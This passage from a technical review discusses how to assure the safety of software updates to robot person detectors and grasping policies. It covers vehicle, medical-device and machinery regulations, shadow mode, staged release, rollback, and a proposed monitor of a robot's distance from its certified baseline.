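An old record of 4.6 million hours gives about the greatest possible benefit. With a longer record, the requirement eventually rises again because, under the assumptions, a very reliable version can have an unreliable successor. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, the old record does not reduce the requirement. The company would need strong evidence to claim 95% confidence, and a higher average score on a test set is not enough.

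### Rules for vehicles, medical devices and machinery

Vehicle makers already have to follow legal rules on software updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) came into force on 22 January 2021 and applies to vehicles that permit software updates, in several categories. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation aims to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model. Haldex's *What is R156?* explains that manufacturers need a system for managing updates and must document each one for authorities and inspections.

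RXSWIN is an identifier for the software relevant to a vehicle's type approval, according to UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*. A similar identifier would help an inspector find out which detector version each robot runs, but not how many people that version fails to detect. ISO 24089:2023 covers the engineering of vehicle software updates, such as preparing an update package and running the campaign that installs it.

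In the United States, the FDA can approve a range of changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, their possible effects, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

This approach suits retrained detectors best, because the manufacturer and the assessor agree on the tests before anyone has a finished version to defend. A plan for the ladder detector could permit additional training images from the same warehouses, with the same camera and network design, as long as the miss rate does not rise in any listed condition. The plan would not cover a new camera or an outdoor yard. TR 5469's model change protocol is similar, but it does not give a developer advance approval.

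The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to replace the 2006 directive in January 2027. It treats a physical or digital change as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if it requires either new protective devices that alter the existing safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

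The legal definition of a substantial modification cannot replace the impact analysis, because it excludes some updates that make a robot less safe. A retraining that the robot's manufacturer had planned would not be a substantial modification, even if the new detector missed more people. A warehouse would probably be making one if it installed another company's grasping policy and had to connect an extra scanner to the safety controller because the robot now carried heavier loads.

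### Silent running, staged release and rollback

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new detector processes the same images as the old one but cannot control the robot. The company compares their outputs and reviews the disagreements. If 200 robots work 16 hours a day and people enter 10 times an hour per robot, the fleet records 224,000 entries a week. If the new version finds everyone the old one found, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one newly missed person in 75,000 entries, provided the entries are independent.

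Silent running cannot reveal people whom both versions miss, unless another sensor records them. It also puts two networks on the same computer, so the measured response times may not apply once the old version is removed. Silent running is even less informative for a grasping policy, because the new policy's first command might move the arm to a position that the old policy never reaches, and the log would not show what happens next.

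A staged release lets the new version control a few robots first. Ten robots working 16 hours a day for a week accumulate 1,120 hours. That is almost certainly enough to reveal a fault that occurs every 100 hours, but it gives only an 11% chance of revealing one that occurs every 10,000 hours. The first group should include the most difficult sites, because ten robots in one tidy warehouse would show little about how the update performs across the rest of the fleet.

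Rollback restores the previous software version, which limits how long a bad update can do harm. If a problem disappears afterwards, the update was probably the cause. But rollback does not restore the hardware. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a replaced gripper, which can invalidate behaviour that the old software performed correctly. The company should therefore test the old version on the current hardware before relying on it as a fallback. It must also restore the matching thresholds and monitor settings, and change versions only while the robot is in a safe state.

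### Measuring the distance from a certified baseline

Software is not the only thing that changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also calls for impact analysis after sensor recalibration and changes in payloads, tasks or users. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose monitoring such changes continuously. They define a certified region B that contains the robot's approved states and conditions, and measure how far its current state S(t) lies outside:

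Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all b in B

The distance is zero inside the region. Outside it, the robot may continue only while the distance stays within an agreed tolerance. Eide and Holt distinguish changes in the model, the robot's cognitive abilities, its performance at work, and its surroundings. If the robot itself changes too much, it automatically loses some of its permissions. If the surroundings change too much, the company has to recertify the robot or revise its operating domain, because the old baseline no longer applies.

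Regaining permissions takes longer. A person first confirms each consequential action, then supervises a trial, and an audit follows before the robot can return to normal work. Defining this path is worthwhile because, as Eide and Holt point out, operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have an incentive to hide problems.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that the proposal has no experimental results, alarm thresholds or measured error rates. They also concede that nobody can observe the distance directly, so a company would have to monitor several substitutes. These are difficult to combine. Suppose the robot's speed rises by 0.1 m/s, while its detector's miss rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the company uses these numbers as coordinates, the speed contributes 0.1 to the distance and the miss rate only 0.0099, although the detector now misses a hundred times as many people. Different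 units would give a different result, and the proposal does not specify how to choose them.

Behavioural distance may also be a poor guide to which updates matter. In the peg-in-hole simulation, Qin and colleagues found that such measures failed to identify the module with the greatest effect on success. Eide and Holt also leave open whether withdrawing a robot's permissions is itself a safety function. If people depend on that withdrawal to prevent injury, the monitor and the software that carries it out would also need a SIL or PL.
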